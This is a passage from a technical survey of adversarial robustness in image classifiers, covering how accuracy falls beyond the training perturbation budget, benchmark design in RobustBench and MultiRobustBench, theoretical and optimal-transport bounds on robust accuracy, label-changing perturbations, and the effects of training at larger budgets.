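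The pixel values of the two datasets may explain this. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are close to black or white, so a network can undo changes of up to 0.3 by rounding each pixel to whichever is nearer. In principle this works for changes up to almost 0.5, but a network trained only on changes up to 0.3 doesn't have to learn to round correctly over that whole range. Photographs have colours throughout the range, so rounding them would remove information the network needs.

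The sharp drop in accuracy at 0.3 therefore comes more from training than from the digits. A network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained for perturbations of 0.4 kept 90% accuracy at that size. The digits still set a limit just above 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image the same grey.

The robustness of MNIST networks to large perturbations does not extend to every kind of change. The 91% accuracy was at a budget of 0.3, or 76.5/255, which is almost ten times the customary CIFAR-10 budget. But when Shaeiri and colleagues attacked the MNIST network in the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 5, its accuracy was about 30%.

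### A stronger CIFAR-10 network

Better training methods have since raised the accuracy curve on CIFAR-10. Tramèr measured the accuracy of a network that Rebuffi and colleagues had adversarially trained without external data. Tramèr also proved that detecting perturbations of size ε is about as hard as correctly classifying perturbations of size ε/2, and therefore compared each published detector with the network's accuracy at half the detector's perturbation budget.

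| Detector's ℓ∞ budget | Classifier's ℓ∞ budget | Classifier's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 2/255 | 85% |
| 8/255 | 4/255 | 79% |
| 20/255 | 10/255 | 59% |
| 26/255 | 13/255 | 44% |

The attack was APGD with the cross-entropy loss, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, so the true figures are probably a little lower. A rough check suggests the difference is small. Linear interpolation between the figures at 4/255 and 10/255 gives about 66% at 8/255, where Croce and colleagues recorded 64.6% with full AutoAttack for a network from the same work, also trained without external data.

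The newer network from Rebuffi and colleagues is more accurate than Shaeiri and colleagues' baseline, but there is no sign that its accuracy falls more slowly beyond the training budget. It loses 3 points of accuracy for each extra 1/255 between budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, 3.3 points between 4/255 and 10/255, and 5 points between 10/255 and 13/255. The baseline loses 4.4 points for each extra 1/255 between 8/255 and 16/255.

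Tramèr found that a classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues had an accuracy of 66% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.85, 36% at 1.35, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2.0. The last budget is four times the customary one, and 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. The decline is again gradual.

ImageNet accuracy also falls gradually, from 55% at an ℓ∞ perturbation of 1/255 to 30% at 5/255 and 5% at 13/255. These figures come from PGD attacks on adversarially trained classifiers by Engstrom and colleagues, and may belong to more than one network. For MNIST, Tramèr found 94% accuracy at 0.25 for a TRADES network, which agrees with the flat part of the MNIST curve. That test used only a gradient-free attack, so it may have missed some errors.

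### Why RobustBench uses a single budget

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks at a single ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to make many defences comparable, although its designers knew that robustness varies with perturbation size. Perturbations this small should not change an image's true label. Most submitted networks were also built for this budget, so the ranking tests them under the conditions they were designed for. Testing at each extra budget would require another full run of AutoAttack on every network.

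Croce and colleagues criticised DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for testing defences with excessively large perturbations and against kinds of attack they had not been trained to resist. It also averaged accuracy over several attacks, although a real attacker would use the one that works best. Dong and colleagues noted that DEEPSEC generated its perturbations using undefended networks instead of the defences it was testing.

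RobustBench also restricts which networks can enter. A network must:

- have gradients that are generally not zero;
- give the same output every time for the same image;
- produce its output without solving an optimisation problem for each image.

Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. The rules would exclude the network with random noise in the 2020 benchmark, whose accuracy depended heavily on the choice of attack.

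Even with these restrictions, AutoAttack can miss errors. It measured 18.5% accuracy for a network by Xiao and colleagues, who had measured 52.4% themselves. Croce and colleagues then ran AutoAttack's gradient-free attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. RobustBench now flags a network if the gradient-free attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. If an outside researcher finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard also lists the lower accuracy.

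Comparing methods at a single budget is a reasonable way to check whether a new training method beats an old one under the same conditions. But a ranking at 8/255 doesn't show how fast accuracy falls at larger perturbations. It also disadvantages methods with a different goal. For example, Ding and colleagues trained a network to increase each image's distance to the nearest error as far as that image allows, but any distance beyond 8/255 doesn't improve a method's RobustBench score.

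### MultiRobustBench: nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths

A network can also encounter kinds of change that its training did not include. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for 2,880 evaluations in all. Three types limit the change in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The others shift colours, move pixels slightly (two types), alter the image in its compressed JPEG form (two types), or limit the change in LPIPS, which measures the distance between another neural network's representations of the original and altered images.

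In the ℓ∞ norm, the perturbation strengths run from 0.005 to 0.1 (25.5/255) in steps of 0.005. In the ℓ2 norm, they run from 0.125 to 2.5 in steps of 0.125. The ℓ∞-trained networks had a training budget of 8/255, so only 6 of the 20 ℓ∞ strengths are within it. For networks with an ℓ2 training budget of 0.5, only 4 of the 20 ℓ2 strengths are within budget. Most of the tests in both norms therefore measure accuracy beyond the training budget.

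Averaging raw accuracy over all these attacks would mix easy tests with nearly impossible ones. Dai and colleagues therefore compared each network with a reference network trained for the exact attack in question:

**competitiveness ratio = 100 × (accuracy of the tested network) / (accuracy of the reference network)**

The reference is a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, adversarially trained on that type of attack at that strength. Its accuracy is averaged over three training runs. Suppose a network has 60% accuracy at a small budget where the reference has 80%, and 10% at a large budget where the reference has 40%. Those are 75% and 25% of the reference's accuracy, so the network's average score is 50. A network can score above 100 on an attack if it beats the reference, for example because it is larger.

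Dividing by the reference accuracy gives large perturbations more weight than they have in the area under the accuracy curve. Ten more points of accuracy raise the ratio by 12.5 points where the reference has 80%, and by 50 points where it has 20%. This makes sense if the goal is to come close to the achievable accuracy at every strength, but less so if small perturbations are more likely in use, because the average counts all strengths equally.

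The leaderboard gives each network's average ratio over all attacks and its lowest ratio. The best average was 67.76, for a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with extra data. A network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained only on ℓ2 attacks came second with 65.44. No network's lowest ratio was above 3.30. Since no reference can have more than 100% accuracy, every network was right on at most 3.3% of images under its worst attack, while guessing would be right on 10%.

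Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to withstand. Averaged over the 20 strengths, the best ratio for any network was 38.48 against elastic distortions, which shift neighbouring pixels together, and 50.35 against the other pixel-moving attack. A network can therefore have a good ℓ∞ curve and still fail against changes that the ℓ∞ norm describes poorly. A person may not notice an edge moving by one pixel, but the move can change some colour values by almost their full range.

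### What the stability constant measures

Dai and colleagues also wanted to know whether accuracy drops suddenly just outside the attacks used in training. They defined the difficulty of an attack as the error rate of the reference network trained for it. For every pair made up of an attack covered by the network's training and any other attack of similar difficulty, they computed a ratio and kept the largest:

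**stability constant = maximum of |difference in accuracy| / |difference in difficulty|**

Only pairs of attacks whose difficulties differ by three points or less count toward the constant. A low constant means the network does about equally well on attacks of similar difficulty, including those it was not trained on.

| Networks trained in the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255 | Stability constant |
|---|---|
| Variation regularisation | 1,801.00 |
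| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2,056.50 |
| TRADES | 2,164.00 |
| Standard adversarial training | 2,309.50 |

Variation regularisation, which Dai and colleagues developed earlier, trains the network to give similar outputs for any two altered versions of the same image. It had the lowest constant here, as expected from a method designed for stability. Among networks with ℓ2 training, Rebuffi and colleagues' network had the lowest constant, at 457.71, and standard adversarial training had the highest, at 1,110.

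Each of these large numbers comes from a single pair of attacks, so it measures the sharpest change in accuracy between attacks of similar difficulty, not the usual rate of decline. A constant of 2,309.5, for example, could come from two attacks whose difficulties differ by 0.02 points but against which the network's accuracies differ by 46.19 points. The two attacks can be of different types, such as an ℓ∞ perturbation and an elastic distortion. The constant also depends on which attacks count as known, so Dai and colleagues compare it only between networks with the same kind of training.

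To save time, Dai and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for the three norms, and they left out ImageNet because it required too much computation. The project's website plots accuracy against strength for each type of attack, which is more useful than either summary number for seeing where a particular network fails.

### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Many papers still test at only one perturbation budget, typically 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points this out and tests networks with AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A sweep that stops at 8/255 shows how a network behaves within the customary budget but cannot reveal a collapse just beyond it, like the one on MNIST.

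*DRIFT* (2025) tests larger perturbations, up to 20/255, on a defence that uses filtered transformations of the image. On a ViT-B/16 transformer, accuracy under PGD fell only from 76.1% at 2/255 to 68.3% at 8/255, 63.0% at 16/255 and 58.6% at 20/255. In the ℓ2 norm, it fell from 76.7% at a budget of 0.5 to 69.3% at 3.0.

The ℓ∞ curve loses about one point for each extra 1/255, while the CIFAR-10 network by Rebuffi and colleagues lost between three and five. But the attacker in this test did not know about the defence, so the decline may be slow because the perturbations were not designed to defeat it. The undefended network in the 2020 benchmark similarly kept 70% accuracy against perturbations built on a substitute. *DRIFT* treats the figures from this test as an upper bound and reports separate tests with attacks adapted to the defence.

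The largest recent sweep is the 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues, which tested 30 networks on 1,000 images each. Besides running their own attacks, they ran AutoAttack on every network at ten perturbation budgets in each of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. One was the customary budget, and they set the other nine from the distances at which their own attacks had succeeded, so that the tests cover the range where accuracy is falling. Evenly spaced budgets can put most of the tests where accuracy barely changes.

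AutoAttack sweeps were more reliable in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ2 norm. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack's optimality was between 98.3% and 99.9% for all 30 networks, so its curves were close to the best known ones over the whole range of perturbations. In ℓ2, its optimality fell as low as 93.7%, for an ImageNet network with ℓ∞ training. Part of that shortfall may come from drawing straight lines between ten points, but an ℓ2 curve from AutoAttack can still make a network look noticeably more robust than it is.

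On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking when the budget changed. Since only one pair of ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the usual budget, most of these changes must happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy still strongly influences the order. Current adversarially trained networks that rank higher on RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard are usually more accurate at larger perturbations too, although their rank does not show how much accuracy is left.

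## How much accuracy would the best possible classifier lose?

Better training might recover some of the accuracy that networks in published sweeps lose as perturbations grow. The rest may be impossible for any classifier to recover, because the attacker destroys information that identifies the class. Nobody knows the best achievable robust accuracy on photographs, but we can calculate it exactly for simple artificial data, and researchers have computed limits for real datasets.

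### An exact answer for two Gaussian classes

Suppose each input is a list of numbers, called features, and belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Feature i averages μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1, with independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift each feature by up to ε. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal solved a more general version of this problem in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019).

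A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. We can find its best weights in four steps.

1. Multiply the sum by y, so that a positive result always means a correct answer. Without an attack, the result has mean Σwᵢμᵢ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of the list of weights.
2. The attacker does the most damage by shifting every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the result. This lowers it by ε·Σ|wᵢ|.
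3. Robust accuracy is therefore Φ((Σwᵢμᵢ − ε·Σ|wᵢ|) / (σ‖w‖₂)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.
4. A weight with the same sign as μᵢ adds |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε) to the numerator. If |μᵢ| is smaller than ε, this is negative, so the best weight is zero. For the other features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best weights are proportional to |μᵢ| − ε.

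Putting these weights into the formula gives

**best robust accuracy = Φ(‖(|μ| − ε)₊‖₂ / σ)**

where the subscript + means that negative entries become zero. In other words, the best robust classifier shrinks the mean of every feature by ε and ignores the features whose means are smaller than that.

A nonlinear classifier can't do better. The attacker can shift each feature of every input towards the other class's mean by ε or |μᵢ|, whichever is smaller. The attacked inputs form two Gaussian classes whose means have coordinates of size (|μᵢ| − ε)₊. The formula gives the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on these two classes, even if it knows about the attack.

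Suppose σ = 1, and there is one strong feature with mean 1.5 and 100 weak features with mean 0.2 each. A perturbation of ε = 0.1 reduces the strong feature's mean to 1.4 and each weak feature's mean to 0.1. The vector of reduced means has length √(1.4² + 100 × 0.1²) = 1.72, so the best possible accuracy at this ε is Φ(1.72) = 95.7%.

| ε | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same classifier | Robust accuracy of the classifier that is best on clean data |
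|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 90.3% | 93.3% | 78.2% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 3.6% |
| 1.0 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 0.0% |

The best classifier on clean data uses the means as weights. Its robust accuracy is Φ(2.5 − 8.6ε), which falls quickly because the 100 weak features account for 20 of the 21.5 units of weight. At ε = 0.5, the attacker pushes every weak feature well past zero, so these features indicate the wrong class and the classifier does far worse than guessing.

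The best possible accuracy still falls, but more slowly. For each extra 0.1 of budget, it drops about 4.5 points between 0 and 0.2, and about 2 points between 0.2 and 0.5. Bhagoji and colleagues explain that this kind of slowdown happens because a larger budget does no further damage to a feature the attacker has already erased. Here only the strong feature is left after 0.2, and accuracy reaches 50%, the level of guessing, at ε = 1.5. These budgets are in units of the noise, so they aren't comparable with 8/255 on images.

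### When robustness conflicts with clean accuracy

From ε = 0.2 onwards, the best robust classifier in the example has 93.3% clean accuracy, six points below the 99.4% that is possible without an attacker. It loses those points because it ignores the weak features, which are useful on clean data.

Whether robustness conflicts with clean accuracy depends on the attacker's norm. The noise in the example is equally large in every direction, and so are the perturbations an ℓ2 norm allows. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the same weights are best against an ℓ2 attacker at every budget, so making the classifier robust doesn't reduce its clean accuracy. The best robust accuracy is Φ((‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ), or 97.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

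In the ℓ∞ norm, the conflict can be much larger than six points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyzes data with one strong feature that equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. The data also have many weak Gaussian features with mean ηy, where η is small. With enough weak features, their average alone identifies the class more than 99% of the time. But an attacker with a budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that the weak features look exactly like those of the other class.

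Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with at least 1 − δ clean accuracy has at most δp/(1 − p) robust accuracy against this attacker. If p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

1. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs. The classifier makes errors on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must be right on at least four fifths of that 5%. It can do this only by following the weak features when they disagree with the strong one.
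2. On the other 95% of inputs, the strong feature is right. The attacker reverses the weak features, and the altered inputs look exactly like clean inputs from the other class whose strong feature is wrong.
3. The classifier follows the weak features again, so it is now wrong at least four fifths of the time. It is right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all inputs. The remaining 5% of inputs can't raise this limit.

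A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy both with and without the attack. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 96% cuts the highest possible robust accuracy from 95% to 76%. At 99% clean accuracy, the highest possible robust accuracy is 19%.

Collecting more data would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the distribution of the data. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, reached a similar conclusion for Gaussian classes like those above. They compared standard and robust linear classifiers on clean data, measuring linear loss instead of accuracy. With unlimited training data, the gap in loss disappears if every useful feature has a mean above ε, but stays positive if any has a mean below ε.

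Real images don't come with a list of strong and weak features, so these results only suggest what might happen with real images. Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. The standard classifier gave some weight even to features weakly linked to the label, while the robust one gave no weight to features whose link was below a certain strength. They also made a classifier robust without adversarial training by training it only on the more strongly linked features. Adding weaker ones raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

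### Features that medical images lose

A study of medical images from 2026 gives more direct evidence that networks use fragile features which carry real information. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, used five classification tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. A nonrobust feature, in their terms, is a pattern that helps to predict the label but that a small perturbation can switch to indicate another class. To test whether such patterns are useful on their own, they repeated an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues had designed for ordinary photographs:

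1. Train a network on the original images.
2. For each training image that the network classifies correctly, pick a label at random. Use 100 steps of PGD to change the image by up to 4/255 so that the network gives it that label.
3. Store the altered image with the random label. To a specialist, the new dataset looks like the old one with the wrong labels.
4. Train a second network on the new dataset, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

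The visible content of the new training images has no relation to their labels, so the second network can learn only from the small patterns that the attack added. It still reached 59.2% accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays where guessing would give 50%. (All accuracies in the study are averages over the classes, so that common classes don't dominate.) The patterns that fooled the first network must therefore also occur in real images and help classify them.

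Mouton and colleagues then trained networks adversarially at 4/255, which discourages them from using such patterns. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points, depending on the task. On PathMNIST it fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, from 82.9% to 72.6%. Under AutoAttack, networks with ordinary training lost almost all of their accuracy, while the adversarially trained ones kept most of theirs.

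| Task | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| OctMNIST | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| OrganSMNIST | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| BreastMNIST | 74.8% | 64.8% |

Training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy slightly further, as we would expect if a larger budget rules out more features. The relabelling experiment is stronger evidence, because adversarial training is difficult and some of the 2 to 12 points lost may come from training that did not find the best robust classifier.

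The information in the fragile patterns is also less dependable than it looks. When Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images, the adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one on four of the five tasks. On OctMNIST it scored 60.9%, compared with 27.7% for the ordinary network. All the images were 32 × 32 pixels and all the networks had the same design, so these effects may be larger or smaller in clinical systems.

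### Images that an attacker can move to the same place

The Gaussian formula needs the exact distribution of the data, which nobody has for photographs. Bhagoji and colleagues derived another limit that can be computed from a collection of images. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a horse are at most 2ε apart. The attacker can then change each by up to ε to produce the same picture, halfway between them. The classifier gives that picture a single label, so it must get at least one of the two wrong.

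For two classes with n images each, the smallest possible error follows from counting such pairs:

1. Measure the distance from every image in one class to every image in the other.
2. Mark each pair whose distance is 2ε or less.
3. Find the largest set of marked pairs in which no image appears twice.
4. If this set has m pairs, every classifier makes at least m errors on the 2n images.

With 2,000 images per class and 400 pairs, for example, the classifier must get at least 400 of the 4,000 images wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 90%. Step 3 prevents overcounting. If one odd cat picture is close to 50 horse pictures, the classifier can get all 50 horses right by misclassifying the cat, so only one error is guaranteed.

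This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. The cost of matching two images is 0 if they are within 2ε of each other and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest possible average cost, the smallest possible error is (1 − C)/2. In the example, C is 0.8, so the error is again 10%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves this error, so no higher lower bound on error is possible for the same images.

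Earlier theories mostly attributed adversarial examples to errors that a classifier already makes on clean data. Dohmatob (2020) points out in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that the transport lower bound on error under attack can be above zero even when clean accuracy is 100%. The bound also applies to attacks that have no natural measure of distance, such as erasing pixels.

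Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for classes 3 and 7 of each dataset (cats and horses in CIFAR-10), using 2,000 training images per class. Pydi and Jog (2019) found a simpler proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* and computed the bound for classes 3 and 5 (cats and dogs in CIFAR-10).

| Classes | Norm | Budget | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
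| MNIST, 3 and 7 | ℓ∞ | 0.4 | about 0% |
| MNIST, 3 and 7 | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | ℓ∞ | 40/255 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, cats and horses | ℓ∞ | 51/255 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | ℓ2 | 3 | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the lower bound on error is still zero at five times the customary ℓ∞ budget or six times the customary ℓ2 budget. Adversarial training fails at much smaller budgets. In the ℓ2 norm, Bhagoji and colleagues could not get it to converge on images of cats and horses at budgets above 1.5. Below that, the trained network's error was higher than the bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew.

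### Why the computed bounds may be too low

A few thousand images are a tiny sample of all possible pictures of cats and dogs, and are likely to be far apart in a space with 3,072 dimensions. A larger collection would include more cats that resemble dogs, and so more pairs within the attacker's reach. Pydi and Jog think it is unreasonable to expect a classifier to be perfectly robust on the true distribution when the perturbation budget is very large.

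They therefore also replaced each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it, as if the dataset included many noisy copies. With a noise level of half the average distance between the two classes, any cat-versus-dog classifier has an error of at least 25% at an ℓ2 budget of 3. But with noise that strong, the clouds of two images at the average distance overlap so much that the best classifier would confuse them 16% of the time even without an attack. The 25% minimum therefore applies to very noisy images and gives little information about ordinary photographs.

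These bounds are also limited to two classes at a time. With ten classes, an attacker may be able to move three or more images with different labels to the same point. If the classifier can choose labels at random, considering these images only in pairs underestimates the damage. With three such images, the pairwise limits would allow the classifier to be right half the time on each, but it can be right at most a third of the time on average because the probabilities of the three labels can't add up to more than one.

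Checking every possible group takes too long for large datasets. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024), García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues ignored groups above a chosen size, which can only lower the bound, so it stays valid. With 100 images from each of the ten classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, allowing groups of three as well as pairs barely changed the bound as long as the forced error was below 30%. In a smaller test with four classes of 50 images each, the bound from pairs alone nearly matched the exact value over about the same range.

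At these budgets, three images from different classes rarely lie close enough together to matter, so ignoring larger groups has little effect on the two-class bounds. The shortage of images is a bigger concern, and a sample of 100 per class makes it worse.

### How far apart are real image classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes in four datasets. For each training image, they found the closest training image with a different label, in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker can perturb two training images with different labels into the same image only if the perturbation budget is at least half the smallest of these distances.

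| Dataset | Budget usual in experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Budget needed to make two images meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Test images were slightly farther from training images of other classes, with a minimum distance of 0.220 for CIFAR-10.

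On CIFAR-10, two training images with different labels can't be made identical, even by perturbing both, if the budget is below about 27/255. Shaeiri and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network whose accuracy fell from 53% at 8/255 to 18% at 16/255, and both budgets are well below that limit. Overlap between the classes in the dataset therefore can't explain the fall.

Yang and colleagues also proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the attacker can move an image by less than r. The altered image is then less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class. A classifier that picks the nearest class is always right, with or without an attack. They also built neural networks with both high accuracy and high robustness on some of the datasets, to show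 that networks can represent such a classifier.

This does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the Gaussian features in their data overlap. Yang and colleagues argue that real image classes don't overlap in this way, and that current training methods cause the loss of clean accuracy. The networks in their experiments did much better on training images than on test images, which also suggests a cause other than overlap. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, writing that even if a perfect classifier exists, networks may still get some of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when adversarial training makes those features unusable.

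Finding such a classifier is much harder than proving that it exists. The nearest-class rule requires every image that belongs to each class, but a real classifier has only the training images. The rule can then only compare an image with the nearest training image. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that this can fail because an image may be far from every other class and even further from the other images in its own class. The nearest training image then has the wrong label, although the classes are well separated.

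The distance between classes also doesn't fully predict how robust a trained network will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared altered versions of MNIST. Robust accuracy was generally higher on versions with larger distances between classes, but it differed between some versions with equal distances. For example, networks trained on a smoothed version were less robust than those trained on the original digits, even when the distances matched.

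Yang and colleagues' measurements are strong evidence that an attacker with the usual perturbation budgets can't turn images from different classes in these datasets into the same image. The measurements are weaker evidence about images outside the datasets, some of which may lie between the classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such images to be rare, because none appeared in the test sets.

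### Changes that alter the true label

An attacker can produce images that don't resemble those in a dataset. Some changes within the budget may alter an image so much that a person would label it differently. A classifier that keeps its original answer on such an image counts as robust, but the answer is wrong.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of error:

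- A sensitivity error occurs when a change leaves the human label the same but alters the classifier's answer. This is the usual kind of adversarial example.
- An invariance error occurs when a change alters the human label but leaves the classifier's answer the same.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can't separate changes that alter what an image shows from changes that don't, because they match human perception poorly. In one example, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch recognisable. A classifier that withstands every change of size 19 correctly ignores the noise, but it also calls the pineapple a goldfinch. If it withstands only changes too small to replace the bird, it may still be fooled by larger changes that a person would ignore. Tramèr and colleagues proved that designing a distance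 without this problem is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, since anyone with such a distance could label an image by finding the nearest labelled one.

They tested how often perturbations change the label on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it within the perturbation budget. In a separate version, people made the changes by hand. A panel then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if more than 70% of the panel agreed on a new digit.

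| ℓ∞ budget | Label changed by the program | Label changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The panel never changed its label on unaltered digits. The program probably misses many possible changes, since people working by hand did much better at 0.4. The figures for changes made by hand are also minimums, because someone else might succeed where these attempts failed.

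Tramèr and colleagues then showed the altered digits to a network that is proven to give the correct original label for 87% of test digits under every change of up to 0.4. It agreed with the panel on 60% of the digits altered by the program and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Because the guarantee held, the network kept labeling a digit as a 3 even after the attacker had turned it into a 5.

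The usual definition of robust accuracy always counts the original label as correct, so the best achievable score doesn't fall when a perturbation changes the label people would give. But at a budget of 0.4, a classifier that labelled every digit as the panel did would have a robust accuracy of at most 12%. The MNIST network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained for that budget scored 90%. Much of that score must therefore come from digits that the network would label differently from people after some permitted change.

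The distance between classes doesn't rule out label changes either. No two MNIST training images with different labels can be perturbed into the same image at a budget of 0.3, but people could change the label of 26% of digits at that budget. The altered digits weren't in the dataset, so measuring the dataset could not reveal them. The perfect classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would make invariance errors on these digits, because it would give each one the label of the image it came from.

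More robust networks also matched the panel's labels less often. Even networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes smaller than 0.1 made more invariance errors than undefended ones. Some training methods are designed to avoid this by accounting for changes in the label.

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large changes. They expect the same conflict on photographs once networks become robust enough. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is much smaller than either budget in their MNIST test, so changes of that size should alter an image's true label less often. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images levels off near 90%, which would explain only part of the 26% error of the best network on RobustBench.

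## Why not train against larger perturbations?

Most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are trained on perturbations of up to 8/255, and they label few images correctly at 16/255. Training at 16/255 with the standard method raises accuracy at that size but greatly lowers accuracy on clean images. With some other methods, training at 16/255 lowers accuracy at every perturbation size.

### Crossing training and test budgets

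In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, each at 8/255 and at 16/255, and attacked every network at three budgets. The figures below come from GAMA, a gradient attack with 100 steps. At 8/255 they also ran AutoAttack, which gave accuracies at most 0.6 points lower.

| Training method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
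|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 30.8% | 15.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 37.0% | 26.7% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 15.2% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.7% | 34.3% | 22.9% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 20.2% | 10.1% |

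With standard adversarial training, doubling the training budget lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and raises accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points. The network with the smaller budget loses about 4 points for each extra 1/255 of perturbation, while the one with the larger budget starts lower and loses about 2.4. The two accuracy curves cross near 9/255. If we join the measured points with straight lines, average accuracy between 0 and 16/255 is about 48% for the first network and 46% for the second. Over this range, the larger budget improves accuracy on large perturbations and reduces it on small ones, without raising the average.

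Friendly adversarial training stops each attack soon after it succeeds, and lets attacks run longer as training goes on. The trade-off is the same but milder, as clean accuracy falls by 9 points and accuracy against perturbations of 16/255 rises by 8.

When the training budget for TRADES rises from 8/255 to 16/255, its clean accuracy falls by 5 points, its accuracy at 8/255 by 14 and its accuracy at 16/255 by 9. The images can't explain the drop at 16/255, because training at 8/255 produced a network that is more accurate at that perturbation size, and training at 16/255 failed to find one as good.

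### The TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019. Standard adversarial training asks for the correct label on the attacked image. TRADES splits this into a demand for the correct label on the clean image and a demand that the attack should change the output as little as possible:

**minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) + β · maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]**

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two such lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The attacker looks for the change to the image that moves the probabilities furthest, regardless of the label. The weight β sets how much this movement counts compared with an error on the clean image.

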